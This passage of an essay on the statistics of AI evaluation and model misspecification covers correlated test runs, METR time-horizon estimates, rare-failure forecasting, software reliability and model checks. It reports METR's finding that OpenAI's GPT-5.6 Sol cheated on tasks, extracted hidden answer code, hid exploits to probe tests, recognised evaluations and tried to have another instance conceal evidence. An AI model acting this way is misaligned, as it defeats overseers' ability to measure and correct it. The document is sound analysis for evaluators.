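The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 100 of the 10,000 runs were in Portuguese, the limit for Portuguese is 3 per cent.

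*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for people who review medical trials, recommends asking two things about a report of zero events: how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. The rule of three deals only with the number of patients. In an AI evaluation, it relies on at least four assumptions:

- The test inputs resemble the inputs in use.
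- The runs are independent.
- The system behaves the same way under test as in use.
- The score measures what the evaluator cares about.

More runs lower the limit only if these assumptions hold. If the test has the wrong proportions of each kind of input, for instance, the estimate can be off by a factor of four however many runs there are, as it was for the system that failed more often on unusual requests.

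### Runs that share something

Evaluators often generate their test prompts from a modest number of templates, so the runs are not independent. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two runs. The variance of their average follows the same formula as the average of several correlated models. Setting it equal to the variance of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent runs gives the effective sample size:

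$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, 10,000 runs give as much information as about 99 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a limit of 3 per cent, or three million failures in 100 million uses, instead of 0.03 per cent. Testing for longer hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ always stays below $1/\rho$, which is 100 here. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) solves the formula for $n$, the number of runs needed to match a given number of independent ones. With this $\rho$, it takes 99 runs to match 50 independent ones and about 9,800 to match 99.

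The effective sample size comes from the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide when there are no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies smoothly from one group of runs to another. Suppose all 10,000 runs use one template, and the correlation within a template is 0.01. The limit on the average failure rate across templates is then about 0.65 per cent, lower than the 3 per cent that the effective sample size gives. Now suppose that 5 per cent of templates never cause a failure and the rest cause one 17 per cent of the time. The correlation is again 0.01, and an evaluator has a 5 per cent chance of picking a harmless template and seeing 10,000 clean runs, even though the average failure rate is 16 per cent. The evaluator can't determine from the clean runs which description is right.

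Spreading the same 10,000 runs over 100 templates would raise the effective sample size from 99 to about 5,000. It would also expose the second situation almost immediately, since most templates would produce failures.

The correlations in real benchmarks can be much larger than 0.01. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, derives about 45 questions from each of its rules. A model that gets one question about a rule right tends to get the others right too, with a correlation of about 0.9, so roughly 5,200 questions provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones. For a model that is right 75 per cent of the time, this correlation increases the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. None of the differences within the four closest pairs of leading models remained statistically significant once the analysis treated each rule as a single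 observation.

Asking one language model to grade the same answer repeatedly adds even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 among repeated ratings, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated grader, ten more ratings would add the equivalent of less than 0.01 of an independent rating.

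Correlation isn't always a problem, though. In Arena, a large collection of human votes comparing pairs of model answers, people rarely reuse a prompt, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* finds that allowing for correlation within prompts barely changes the standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the scores themselves. If scores within a cluster are uncorrelated, the formula gives the ordinary standard error, and if they are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation. The evaluator still has to know what the clusters are, and one who believes that runs are isolated has no reason to group them. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other during an OpenAI evaluation the month before.

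### When the scoring rule decides the answer

A failure rate can be measured per prompt or per response. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the documentation for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2 per cent. In one of those four cases, about half of the sampled responses were bad. The published figures aren't enough to work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

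METR's results show how large an effect a scoring rule can have. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of software task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. METR (2026) warned in January that the time horizon is not the length of time an AI system can work independently, and that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

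In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depends on what one does with these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
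|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The interval in the top row doesn't contain either of the other estimates. It describes how the result might vary with a different sample of tasks and attempts, but not with a different scoring rule. More attempts would narrow the interval, but the top and bottom rows would still measure different abilities: solving a task within the rules, and getting a passing score by any means.

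Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated means assuming that it would have done about as well on those tasks without cheating as it did on the rest. But a model may well cheat mostly on tasks it can't solve, in which case discarding those attempts overstates its ability. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models on software and research tasks, and based this partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but the conclusion therefore depends largely on evidence from outside the test.

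### A better record with a lower score

The form of the curve can matter as well. METR (2026) examined its own statistical model in March in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. For a task that takes a person time $t$, the model gives the AI system a chance of success of

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both by maximum likelihood to about 230 tasks, with typically eight attempts at each.

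On this curve, success at very short tasks is almost certain. Real systems occasionally fail them, and because the curve gives these failures a probability near zero, each one greatly lowers the likelihood of the fit. A few are enough to flatten the whole curve. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the data do little to constrain the curve at long task lengths, and for a strong model the flatter curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length.

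METR showed that strictly better test results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. It took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest measured horizon, and replaced those on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Other changes to the analysis also moved the estimate down:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | Time horizon |
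|---|---|
| Standard | 12 h |
| Without tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Both | 5 h 20 min |

The public tasks made a difference mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful that involve optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR takes the result to illustrate how much a few tasks can matter.

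The errors in the task lengths come from the people who did the tasks. METR estimates that 80 per cent of single timings are within a factor of about three of the true length. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizon of any model that solves those tasks. To correct for this, METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how the estimate changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It stresses that this correction is very uncertain. Timing more people would reduce the errors, but more attempts by the AI system would not.

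METR still thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. That choice already gives intervals of about a factor of two in each direction, and most of the alternative analyses stay within them. A larger and more varied set of tasks would therefore probably improve the estimate for Opus 4.6 more than a better curve would, but the result for Sol depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating.

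### Systems that recognise a test

METR also observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This matters because the rule of three applies only if test runs are representative of ordinary runs.

Suppose a system recognises a share $r$ of the tests and never fails one that it recognises. Only the remaining $(1-r)n$ runs say anything about its failure rate in use, so the limit becomes

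$$p < \frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

If the system recognises 90 per cent of 10,000 tests as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent. If it recognises all but ten, the limit is about 26 per cent (using the exact formula, which so few runs require). If it recognises every test, the tests set no limit. This is a failure of identifiability, since a system that is always safe and one that is safe only under test would produce the same record.

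An evaluator would have to find out $r$ in some other way, possibly by reading the model's written reasoning. METR had access to Sol's. METR considers it good practice that OpenAI does not train against this reasoning, since penalising a model for what it writes might teach it to leave out its intentions.

METR finds it reassuring that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, because this suggests that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR says that it could become more worried if future models displayed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. Some of the incidents that OpenAI reported suggest that this could happen, including attempts by the model to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence.

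Catching overt faults provides limited reassurance, because it shows that monitoring works on overt faults, while a tendency that includes hiding itself is by definition harder to catch. A drop in visible faults also raises an identifiability problem, because the model may be behaving better or hiding its faults better. METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot distinguish these explanations without deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but it doesn't want readers to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

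### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A pass-or-fail score doesn't record how close each run came to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, try to recover this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model's output is partly random, so each prompt has some probability of producing a given bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt that produced a refusal in testing may still have a one-in-a-million probability of producing the bad behaviour.

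For many bad outputs, we can compute this probability directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, so nobody has to wait for the output to occur. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then borrow from extreme value theory, which Engelke and colleagues recommend for extrapolation, and assume that the far tail of the scores follows a standard shape called the Gumbel form. The highest score that one expects among $n$ prompts then grows in a straight line with $\log n$, so they fit the line to the ten points and extend it.

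For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. A straight line in $\psi$ means the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts, and here it halves. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of $10^{-2}$, and the worst in 100,000 a probability of one in ten. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no failures, even though the forecast implies that one will occur as the number of prompts grows.

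Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give a developer false confidence.

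But the misses can be large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that figure and the 72 per cent cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent were off by a factor of over 3,000 on average.

The method was better than the bell curve at forecasting how often prompts with a high elicitation probability would turn up. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of about six to seven, compared with 2,000 or more for the bell curve. The method also estimated the chance that at least one of many prompts succeeds. At least one success can be almost certain even when no single prompt is likely to succeed. For example, 100,000 prompts that each work one time in 10,000 will succeed about ten times on average.

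In another test, the researchers gave a model 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions that set up an application) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were again fairly accurate. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers might not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

The method assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, only in larger numbers. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and add that real adversaries adapt to the model and users find new applications for it. Their experiments also extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas a popular system handles billions of requests a day. Within a fixed distribution, the method makes much better use of each run than the rule of three, but it can't forecast a failure with a different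 cause. For example, a model that misbehaves only when it handles a company's real payroll may give no high scores on prompts about chemicals.

### An older argument about software

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures decades earlier, when they began to rely on computers to fly aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish the reliability such systems need. A typical requirement was a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight, which means an average time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for one failure is still 114 years.

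Finding and fixing bugs does little to change this. In one experiment they cite, removing six bugs from a program cut its failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed. But each bug is rarer than the one before, and at ten inputs per second the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to show up. Running several separately written versions and combining their outputs by vote would help only if the versions failed independently, and correlated errors make that assumption as doubtful for programs as for climate models.

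Their calculation does allow for a case in which testing is feasible. If a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. They set this case aside because flight controllers don't work that way, but computers have since become much faster, and language models are easy to run in parallel. Showing that a system used a billion times a day fails less than once a day on average would take three billion runs without a failure, which is expensive but no longer absurd.

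Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached similar conclusions in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests feasible, so other doubts mattered more, such as whether one can trust the test software and the rule that decides which outputs are correct. Over the three billion runs, an automatic judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 would produce 300,000 false alarms for people to check. A judge that overlooks one kind of failure would not report it in any of the runs.

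The lowest failure probability an evaluator can credibly claim depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as $10^{-4}$, below which no claim is credible. Their original paper gave three options for when the evidence falls short: using the system with limited confidence, not using it, or openly accepting a less demanding requirement.

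### What monitoring adds and misses

Monitoring a system after release avoids some of the assumptions behind a test. The inputs are real, so evaluators don't have to guess their mix. There are also far more of them, so failures too rare to show up in a test can appear. Monitoring can also detect drift. If an update raises the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, a service with a million monitored uses a day will have about 100 failures daily instead of 10, and someone should notice within a day.

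Jones and colleagues also suggest that a developer could track the highest elicitation probability among recent requests to see a failure approaching before it occurs and forecast how much longer the system can run at low risk. Because the forecast would keep using current requests, it would depend less on old test prompts.

Monitoring still needs a way to detect failures. If a detector catches a share $s$ of the failures, then $n$ uses without an alarm put the failure rate below $3/(sn)$. With 100 million uses and a detector that catches half of all failures, the limit is about six failures per 100 million uses. If no detector covers a behaviour, $s$ is zero and the record sets no limit on its rate. Evaluators can estimate $s$ by planting known failures, but only for kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of.

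User complaints don't solve this problem. Drug regulators have the same difficulty after a medicine reaches the market, when doctors and patients can choose whether to report side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Nobody knows what share of cases people report, and that share presumably depends on how visible the harm is, for AI systems as well as for drugs.

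Some failures do not appear in the recorded data. A coding assistant's log may contain every line it wrote but no record of whether the code later lost a customer's data. Someone who sees only the log may be unable to tell good code from bad, however many sessions they read.

Monitoring covers only the conditions that have occurred. If the harbour master compares every forecast with the gauge, the first storm will reveal the missing wind term, but only after pilots have relied on the forecast. Similarly, monitoring data can't show what an agent does with a bank account if it has never had access to one.

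### Patching and understanding

Many engineers would say that testing, monitoring and patching are good enough in practice, because this is how most software becomes reliable. There is a simple mathematical reason why it works. Suppose that a system has many separate faults, and that the developer notices and fixes each one as soon as it causes a failure. A fault with probability $p$ per use remains after $n$ uses with probability of about $e^{-np}$, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

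$$p\,e^{-np} \le \frac{1}{e\,n} \approx \frac{0.37}{n}$$

Common faults disappear quickly, leaving rare ones. A system that started with 1,000 faults would have an expected failure rate of at most about 4 in a million after 100 million uses. This limit holds however likely each fault was to cause a failure, and the developer doesn't need a theory of why the system fails.

The bound holds only if the developer notices every failure, the fixes work and create no new faults, and the inputs don't change. It also allows each fault to cause at least one failure. That does little harm when a chatbot gives a wrong recipe, but when an agent can delete backups or hide what it did, the first failure may do serious harm, or the developer may never see it.

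The opposing view is that claims about untested conditions require some knowledge of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish claims about the rate of failures, which test results support, from claims that a particular fault is absent, which a proof or an analysis of the design supports. If we are 99 per cent sure that a fault is absent, the chance that it ever causes a failure is at most 1 per cent, even over billions of uses. After 10,000 runs without a failure, we still can't rule out a failure rate high enough to make a failure practically certain in the next 100 million uses.

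It is hard to know when 99 per cent is justified. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Justifying the figure is harder still for learned systems, because their developers did not write the mechanism and have to reconstruct it. Reconstruction can also leave the failure rate unknown. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate street map inside the taxi model, but it took tests with detours to find out how often the model still failed.

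## Finding a structural omission and repairing it

Analysts seldom fully understand a model's mechanism, but they can still test whether the model leaves something out. The tests detect different symptoms, so a model may pass one and fail another. Most of them work on both a learned system and an evaluator's model of it.

### Total misfit and its pattern

The simplest test compares the size of a model's errors with what noise alone would produce. If the noise has a known standard deviation $\sigma$, statisticians compute

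$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(y_i - f(x_i))^2}{\sigma^2}$$

For a correct model this comes to about $n$, less the number of fitted parameters, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2n}$.

The straight line fitted to a parabola between 0 and 1 misses the curvature. If the data have noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, a correct model would score about 98 on 100 observations, with a standard deviation of 14. The missed curvature adds about 14 to the line's score, which is easy to dismiss as chance. With 1,000 observations, it adds about 139, against a standard deviation of 45, and the test detects it.

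The pattern of the residuals shows sooner that the line is wrong. With the same 100 observations, the average residual in the middle third of the range is about 0.11 lower than in the outer two thirds, with a standard error of 0.04. The total doesn't show this because it doesn't include the location or sign of each error. But the analyst has to plot the residuals against the right variable. At the port, the surge would be obvious in a plot of the tide table's errors against wind speed, but might not show up in a plot against the date.

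The test also needs a separate estimate of the noise. An analyst who estimates the noise from the residuals counts the missing curvature as noise, and the total then looks acceptable however badly the line fits.

For data with many variables, Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe training a classifier to tell real observations from ones the model simulated. If the classifier does better than chance, the model is wrong somewhere, though possibly in a way that doesn't matter, since a tiny difference can be enough for high accuracy. If the classifier fails, the model may be good or the classifier may be badly trained.

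### Checks against simulated data

In a posterior predictive check, the analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates new data sets with them, and sees whether the real data set looks like the simulated ones. The result depends heavily on what the analyst chooses to compare.

Suppose an evaluator assumes that an AI system has a single failure rate. In 1,000 test requests, it fails on 9 of 900 routine ones and 30 of 100 unusual ones, so the fitted rate is 3.9 per cent. Data sets simulated at that rate contain about 39 failures on average, the same as the real one, so the model passes a check on total failures. But they contain only about 4 failures among the unusual requests, and almost never more than 10, while the real data set contains 30.

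*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) recommends checking groups that the model leaves out, as here. It also recommends severe tests, which a model would probably fail if it gave misleading answers to the questions that matter most. The paper offers no general way to choose the checks.

The check on total failures was bound to pass because the evaluator had used that total to set the rate. Most posterior predictive checks have a milder version of this problem because they use the same data to fit the model and to judge it. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) reports that their p-values tend to cluster near 1/2 even when the model is right. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) concludes that these checks can therefore miss misspecification, and proposes fitting the model to one part of the data and checking it on another. This leaves less data for each step, which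 may make an error harder to detect.

Holding data out at random doesn't fix missing conditions. According to *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019), such a check tests whether the model's simulated data look like future draws from the same unchanging process. A tide table fitted to calm days would pass a check against other calm days, even if it were wrong in storms.

A failed check may also give little guidance on how to build a better model, as *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) points out. The check on unusual requests is more useful than most because the choice of group already suggests a cause.

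### Splitting the data by conditions

If a model's form is right, its parameters should come out roughly the same under different conditions. The model of the machine with friction fails this test. Two random halves of the 61 readings both give an efficiency of about 0.565, but splitting the readings at an effort of 2 gives 0.605 for the lower part and 0.560 for the upper, a difference of more than 25 standard errors. The machine seems to lose efficiency as effort increases, which is a clue to the cause.

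For this reason, Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend splitting along physically meaningful boundaries. Their main example comes from cosmology, where researchers fit the standard model of the universe to the oldest light, from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and use it to predict today's rate of expansion. Direct measurements using supernovae and other distance indicators give a different rate. Physicists still disagree about whether the model lacks something or one of the measurements has an uncontrolled error.

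The same test can expose a shortcut in a learned system. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues selected chest X-rays so that every enlarged heart in the training data was X-rayed from one direction and every normal chest from the other. Their network scored 97.9 per cent on validation images with the same pairing. On test images it scored 98.2 per cent when the pairing held and 39.6 per cent when the researchers reversed it, so it had largely learned to recognise the direction. They do not claim that this perfect pairing occurs in the original archive. They could run the test only because the archive contained images with the reversed pairing and they knew the direction of each image.

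### Known answers and deliberate changes

In a closure test, analysts apply their method to simulated data for which they know the right answer. Yang and colleagues ran ten such tests of their climate-model calibration, each time treating a different one of their own simulations as the observed climate and trying to recover its parameters. They report that the true values always lay within the ranges their method returned, which were between 2 and 62 per cent as wide as the original ranges.

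Passing the closure test is good evidence that the method works when the model is right, but it can't show that the model resembles the real atmosphere, because the model produced the "observations". A method that assumes an undamped pendulum would also pass a closure test on undamped pendulums.

A more demanding version simulates data with a process that the model leaves out. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues suggest doing this under several theories, to measure how far the data could depart from the model's assumptions before the misfit became visible. The method requires analysts to think of the omitted process first. If they thought of friction, they could simulate the machine with it, fit the frictionless model, and learn not to trust the fitted efficiency before measuring a real machine.

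Analysts can also change an input and check whether the output responds as it should, as Selz and Craig did with weather models. Zhang, Ren and colleagues tried this on an image classifier. During part of its training, pictures of cars carried a faint patch, four pixels square, in one corner. When the researchers added the patch to 9,000 test pictures of other things, the classifier's answer changed in 33.5 per cent of cases, compared with 1.2 per cent for a version trained without the patch.

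A perturbation test can reveal what a system relies on even when its ordinary scores look good. The tester must first suspect a particular flaw and know how the system should respond. The correct response was easy to know for the patch, which should have no effect, but Selz and Craig needed a physics-based model to determine how fast a small disturbance should grow.

### Predictions outside the fitted range

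In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which a simulation is perfect. They argue that the most effective way to learn how a model relates to the real world is to have it repeatedly predict new outcomes. In their view, tests on data already used can show convincingly that a model is inadequate but have limited power to show that it is adequate.

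New outcomes are most useful when they come from new conditions. The line fitted to the parabola does well on any number of new points between 0 and 1. At $x = 2$ it is off by 2.17, so a single observation there would reveal the error, even with noise of 0.2.

The test has two weaknesses besides the difficulty of getting such observations. Failure at $x = 2$ is irrelevant to someone who uses the line only between 0 and 1. Success under one new condition also doesn't guarantee success under the next. For example, the tide table with a term for the second week of January could pass next January and still fail in March.

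### Why passing every test is not proof

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues conclude that no diagnostic can confirm that a model is correctly specified. A test can only compare predictions with observations, and a model with the wrong mechanism can still predict correctly, as when two laws of attraction both fit the circular orbit.

They therefore recommend using several tests with different weaknesses. This raises the chance of both finding a real fault and raising a false alarm. If a correct model has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one.

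Particle physicists guard against flukes by requiring a discrepancy of five standard deviations before they claim a discovery. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues cite the 2003 claim of a new particle, the pentaquark, which reached 4.6 standard deviations but failed to replicate. The right way to deal with a fluke is to collect more data of the same kind.

Another safeguard is to hide the final result until the analysis is complete. Otherwise researchers may look for faults only until the result looks right.

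### A misfit does not show which side is wrong

Once chance is ruled out, the fault may lie in the theory, in some other source of the signal, or in the instrument. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe a case of each.

Two teams set out to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down, and in 1998 they found that it was speeding up. They and other researchers checked whether dust, calibration errors or a biased selection of objects could explain the result. None did. The fault was in the standard model of the time, which had no cosmological constant, a term that can make the expansion accelerate.

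In 2014, the team running the BICEP2 telescope seemed to have made a comparable discovery. They announced that a pattern in the polarisation of the oldest light came from gravitational waves produced in the very early universe. The Keck Array observed the same patch of sky at the same frequency, 150 GHz. *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (2015) found no reason to trust either set of results over the other, but by then much of the signal appeared to come from dust in our own galaxy.

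More observations at 150 GHz could not have separated gravitational waves from dust. In suitable units, gravitational waves give an equally strong signal at every frequency, while dust is much brighter at high ones. Suppose, for illustration, that dust is 20 times brighter at 353 GHz than at 150 GHz. A signal of 10 at 150 GHz could be all waves, all dust or any mixture. At 353 GHz, waves alone would give 10 and dust alone would give 200.

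The Planck satellite had measured polarisation at seven frequencies up to 353 GHz, though less deeply than BICEP2 in that patch. *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) combined the observations and found strong evidence for dust but no statistically significant evidence for gravitational waves. BICEP2's signal was real, but the announcement had attributed it to the wrong source.

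In 2011 the OPERA detector in Italy seemed to show that neutrinos from CERN, about 730 km away, had travelled faster than light, but the team later found faults in its timing equipment. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, but their energies were over a thousand times lower, so they didn't strictly rule out the OPERA result. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova et al., 2011) reports that, after correction, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 8 nanoseconds, which is compatible with the speed of light.

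That measurement used 15,223 neutrino events. Four times as many would have halved the statistical uncertainty but would not have reduced the error from a timing fault.

An evaluator has the same problem when an AI system suddenly scores much worse than expected. The system may have a real weakness, the test software may have failed, or the answer key may be wrong. Running the same test again would not distinguish these explanations, but checking a sample of the failures by hand might.

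### Which observations correct a settled error

Zhang, Ren and colleagues tested how much the choice of observations matters. They invented a search problem in which each candidate has five adjustable properties and a score between 0 and 1. Scores peak near 0.7 in region A, which is broad and easy to find, and at 1.0 in region B, which is narrow and remote. A program started with 32 noisy observations and then chose 300 more, ten at a time, using a flexible statistical model of the scores.

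In 19 of 20 runs, the model ended up ranking A above B, although the true average score was about 0.67 around A and 0.73 around B. The researchers excluded the remaining run, which had found another good region. They then added a few observations to each record, refitted the model and checked the ranking again:

| Observations added | Corrected by random locations | Corrected by locations near B | Corrected by starting at B's exact centre |
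|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

They also built a matching problem that had the same 332 observations, but in which A really was better. None of the additions overturned that correct ranking.

The failure of the random observations is not very surprising. If the useful area around B covered a fifth of the range of each of the five properties, it would make up $0.2^5$, or about 0.03 per cent, of the space. Ten random observations would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, and an even chance would take about 2,200. Random data would probably correct the ranking eventually, but very inefficiently. The error came from a lack of observations around B, since the model could represent B once it had them.

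This small synthetic study made the correction easy. The researchers already knew that B was the region to check, and the added observations contained no noise. They included only runs with the wrong ranking, so finding the error in all 19 does not show how often one could find an unknown error. The correction was also local, as the model's accuracy elsewhere did not improve as much. In one run, the ranking switched to B with one observation, back to A with two, and to B again with five.

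A similar experiment with the car classifier came closer to ordinary training. The researchers retrained it with 50 targeted examples. About half were correctly labelled pictures of other things with the patch, and the rest were clean pictures of cars. After retraining, adding the patch changed about 10 per cent of the classifier's answers, down from 33.5 per cent, and its accuracy on cars rose from 48.3 to 80.5 per cent. When the classifier was retrained on the same pictures without patches, adding the patch still changed about 25 per cent of its answers.

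Zhang, Ren and colleagues say that neither experiment provides a way to discover unknown errors. When the error is unknown, a reasonable approach is to list the plausible explanations and observe where their predictions differ most.

### Choosing a repair

The best repair is usually to add the missing variable or term. This requires some idea of the mechanism, and observations in which the variable changes, so the port would need wind readings from storms as well as calm days. The new term may still have the wrong form, as the quadratic correction for friction did, and an unnecessary term adds estimation error. Thompson and Smith warn that extra detail can make a complex model less accurate, because each addition interacts with the rest and makes the parameters harder to set. A vague discrepancy term is easier to add, but it won't recover the true value of a parameter by itself.

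If nobody can write down the missing process, modellers can build a hybrid that keeps the equations they trust and learns the rest from data. Particle physicists sometimes take the shape of a distribution from a simulation and measure its overall rate. The data must contain the effect of the omission, and the learned part may also absorb effects it shouldn't. A flexible correction fitted to the supernova data of 1998 might have absorbed the acceleration as if it were a calibration fault. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues therefore advise testing a candidate physical explanation before building a correction that could hide it. A hybrid can also have structural errors. Yang and colleagues, for example, could not fit a climate model to two of the observed averages at once, although it already used machine learning for rain formation.

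Widening the stated uncertainty requires less knowledge of the mechanism, but it still requires a realistic idea of the error's size and pattern. Suppose a two-metre surge hits the port on one day in a hundred, and ordinary readings have an error of 10 cm. A single bell curve fitted to all the errors has a standard deviation of about 22 cm and a 95 per cent interval of about 44 cm either way. That interval is more than twice as wide as calm days require and misses every surge, but it looks cautious because it contains about 99 per cent of readings.

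A wider tolerance can also waste good observations. When Yang and colleagues raised the tolerance for all targets at once, far fewer observations helped to narrow the parameters.

Restricting a model to tested conditions requires a way to recognise those conditions in time. The port could withdraw its tide table whenever the weather service forecasts a gale. This is honest and easy, but it leaves pilots without a forecast when they most need one, and it doesn't help with conditions nobody thought to list. Thompson and Smith describe advising a network of humanitarian charities on which forecasts to use. For heatwaves in Pakistan, a reasonably confident forecast is available several days ahead, in time to act. Where a forecast contains almost no information, they recommend leaving it out of the decision, since using it only because it is the best available would waste time.

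Sometimes people can ask a question that the omission doesn't affect. If a storm raises the water equally at two neighbouring ports, the difference between their levels stays predictable. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues point out that such comparisons can cancel even an error nobody has identified, if both sides share it.

Thompson and Smith's other proposal is for situations in which no one can test the forecast before acting on it, as with the climate of 2100. Experts should state a probability that the model fails outright, which they call the probability of a "Big Surprise". If that probability is $s$, the chance of an event $E$ becomes

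$$P(E) = (1-s)\,P_{\text{model}}(E) + s\,P(E \mid \text{surprise})$$

Suppose a model gives a 0.1 per cent chance of a dangerous flood this winter. Experts think there is a 5 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, in which case they would put the chance of a flood at 40 per cent. The combined figure is about 2.1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the experts' estimates, so refining the model's 0.1 per cent would hardly change the answer.

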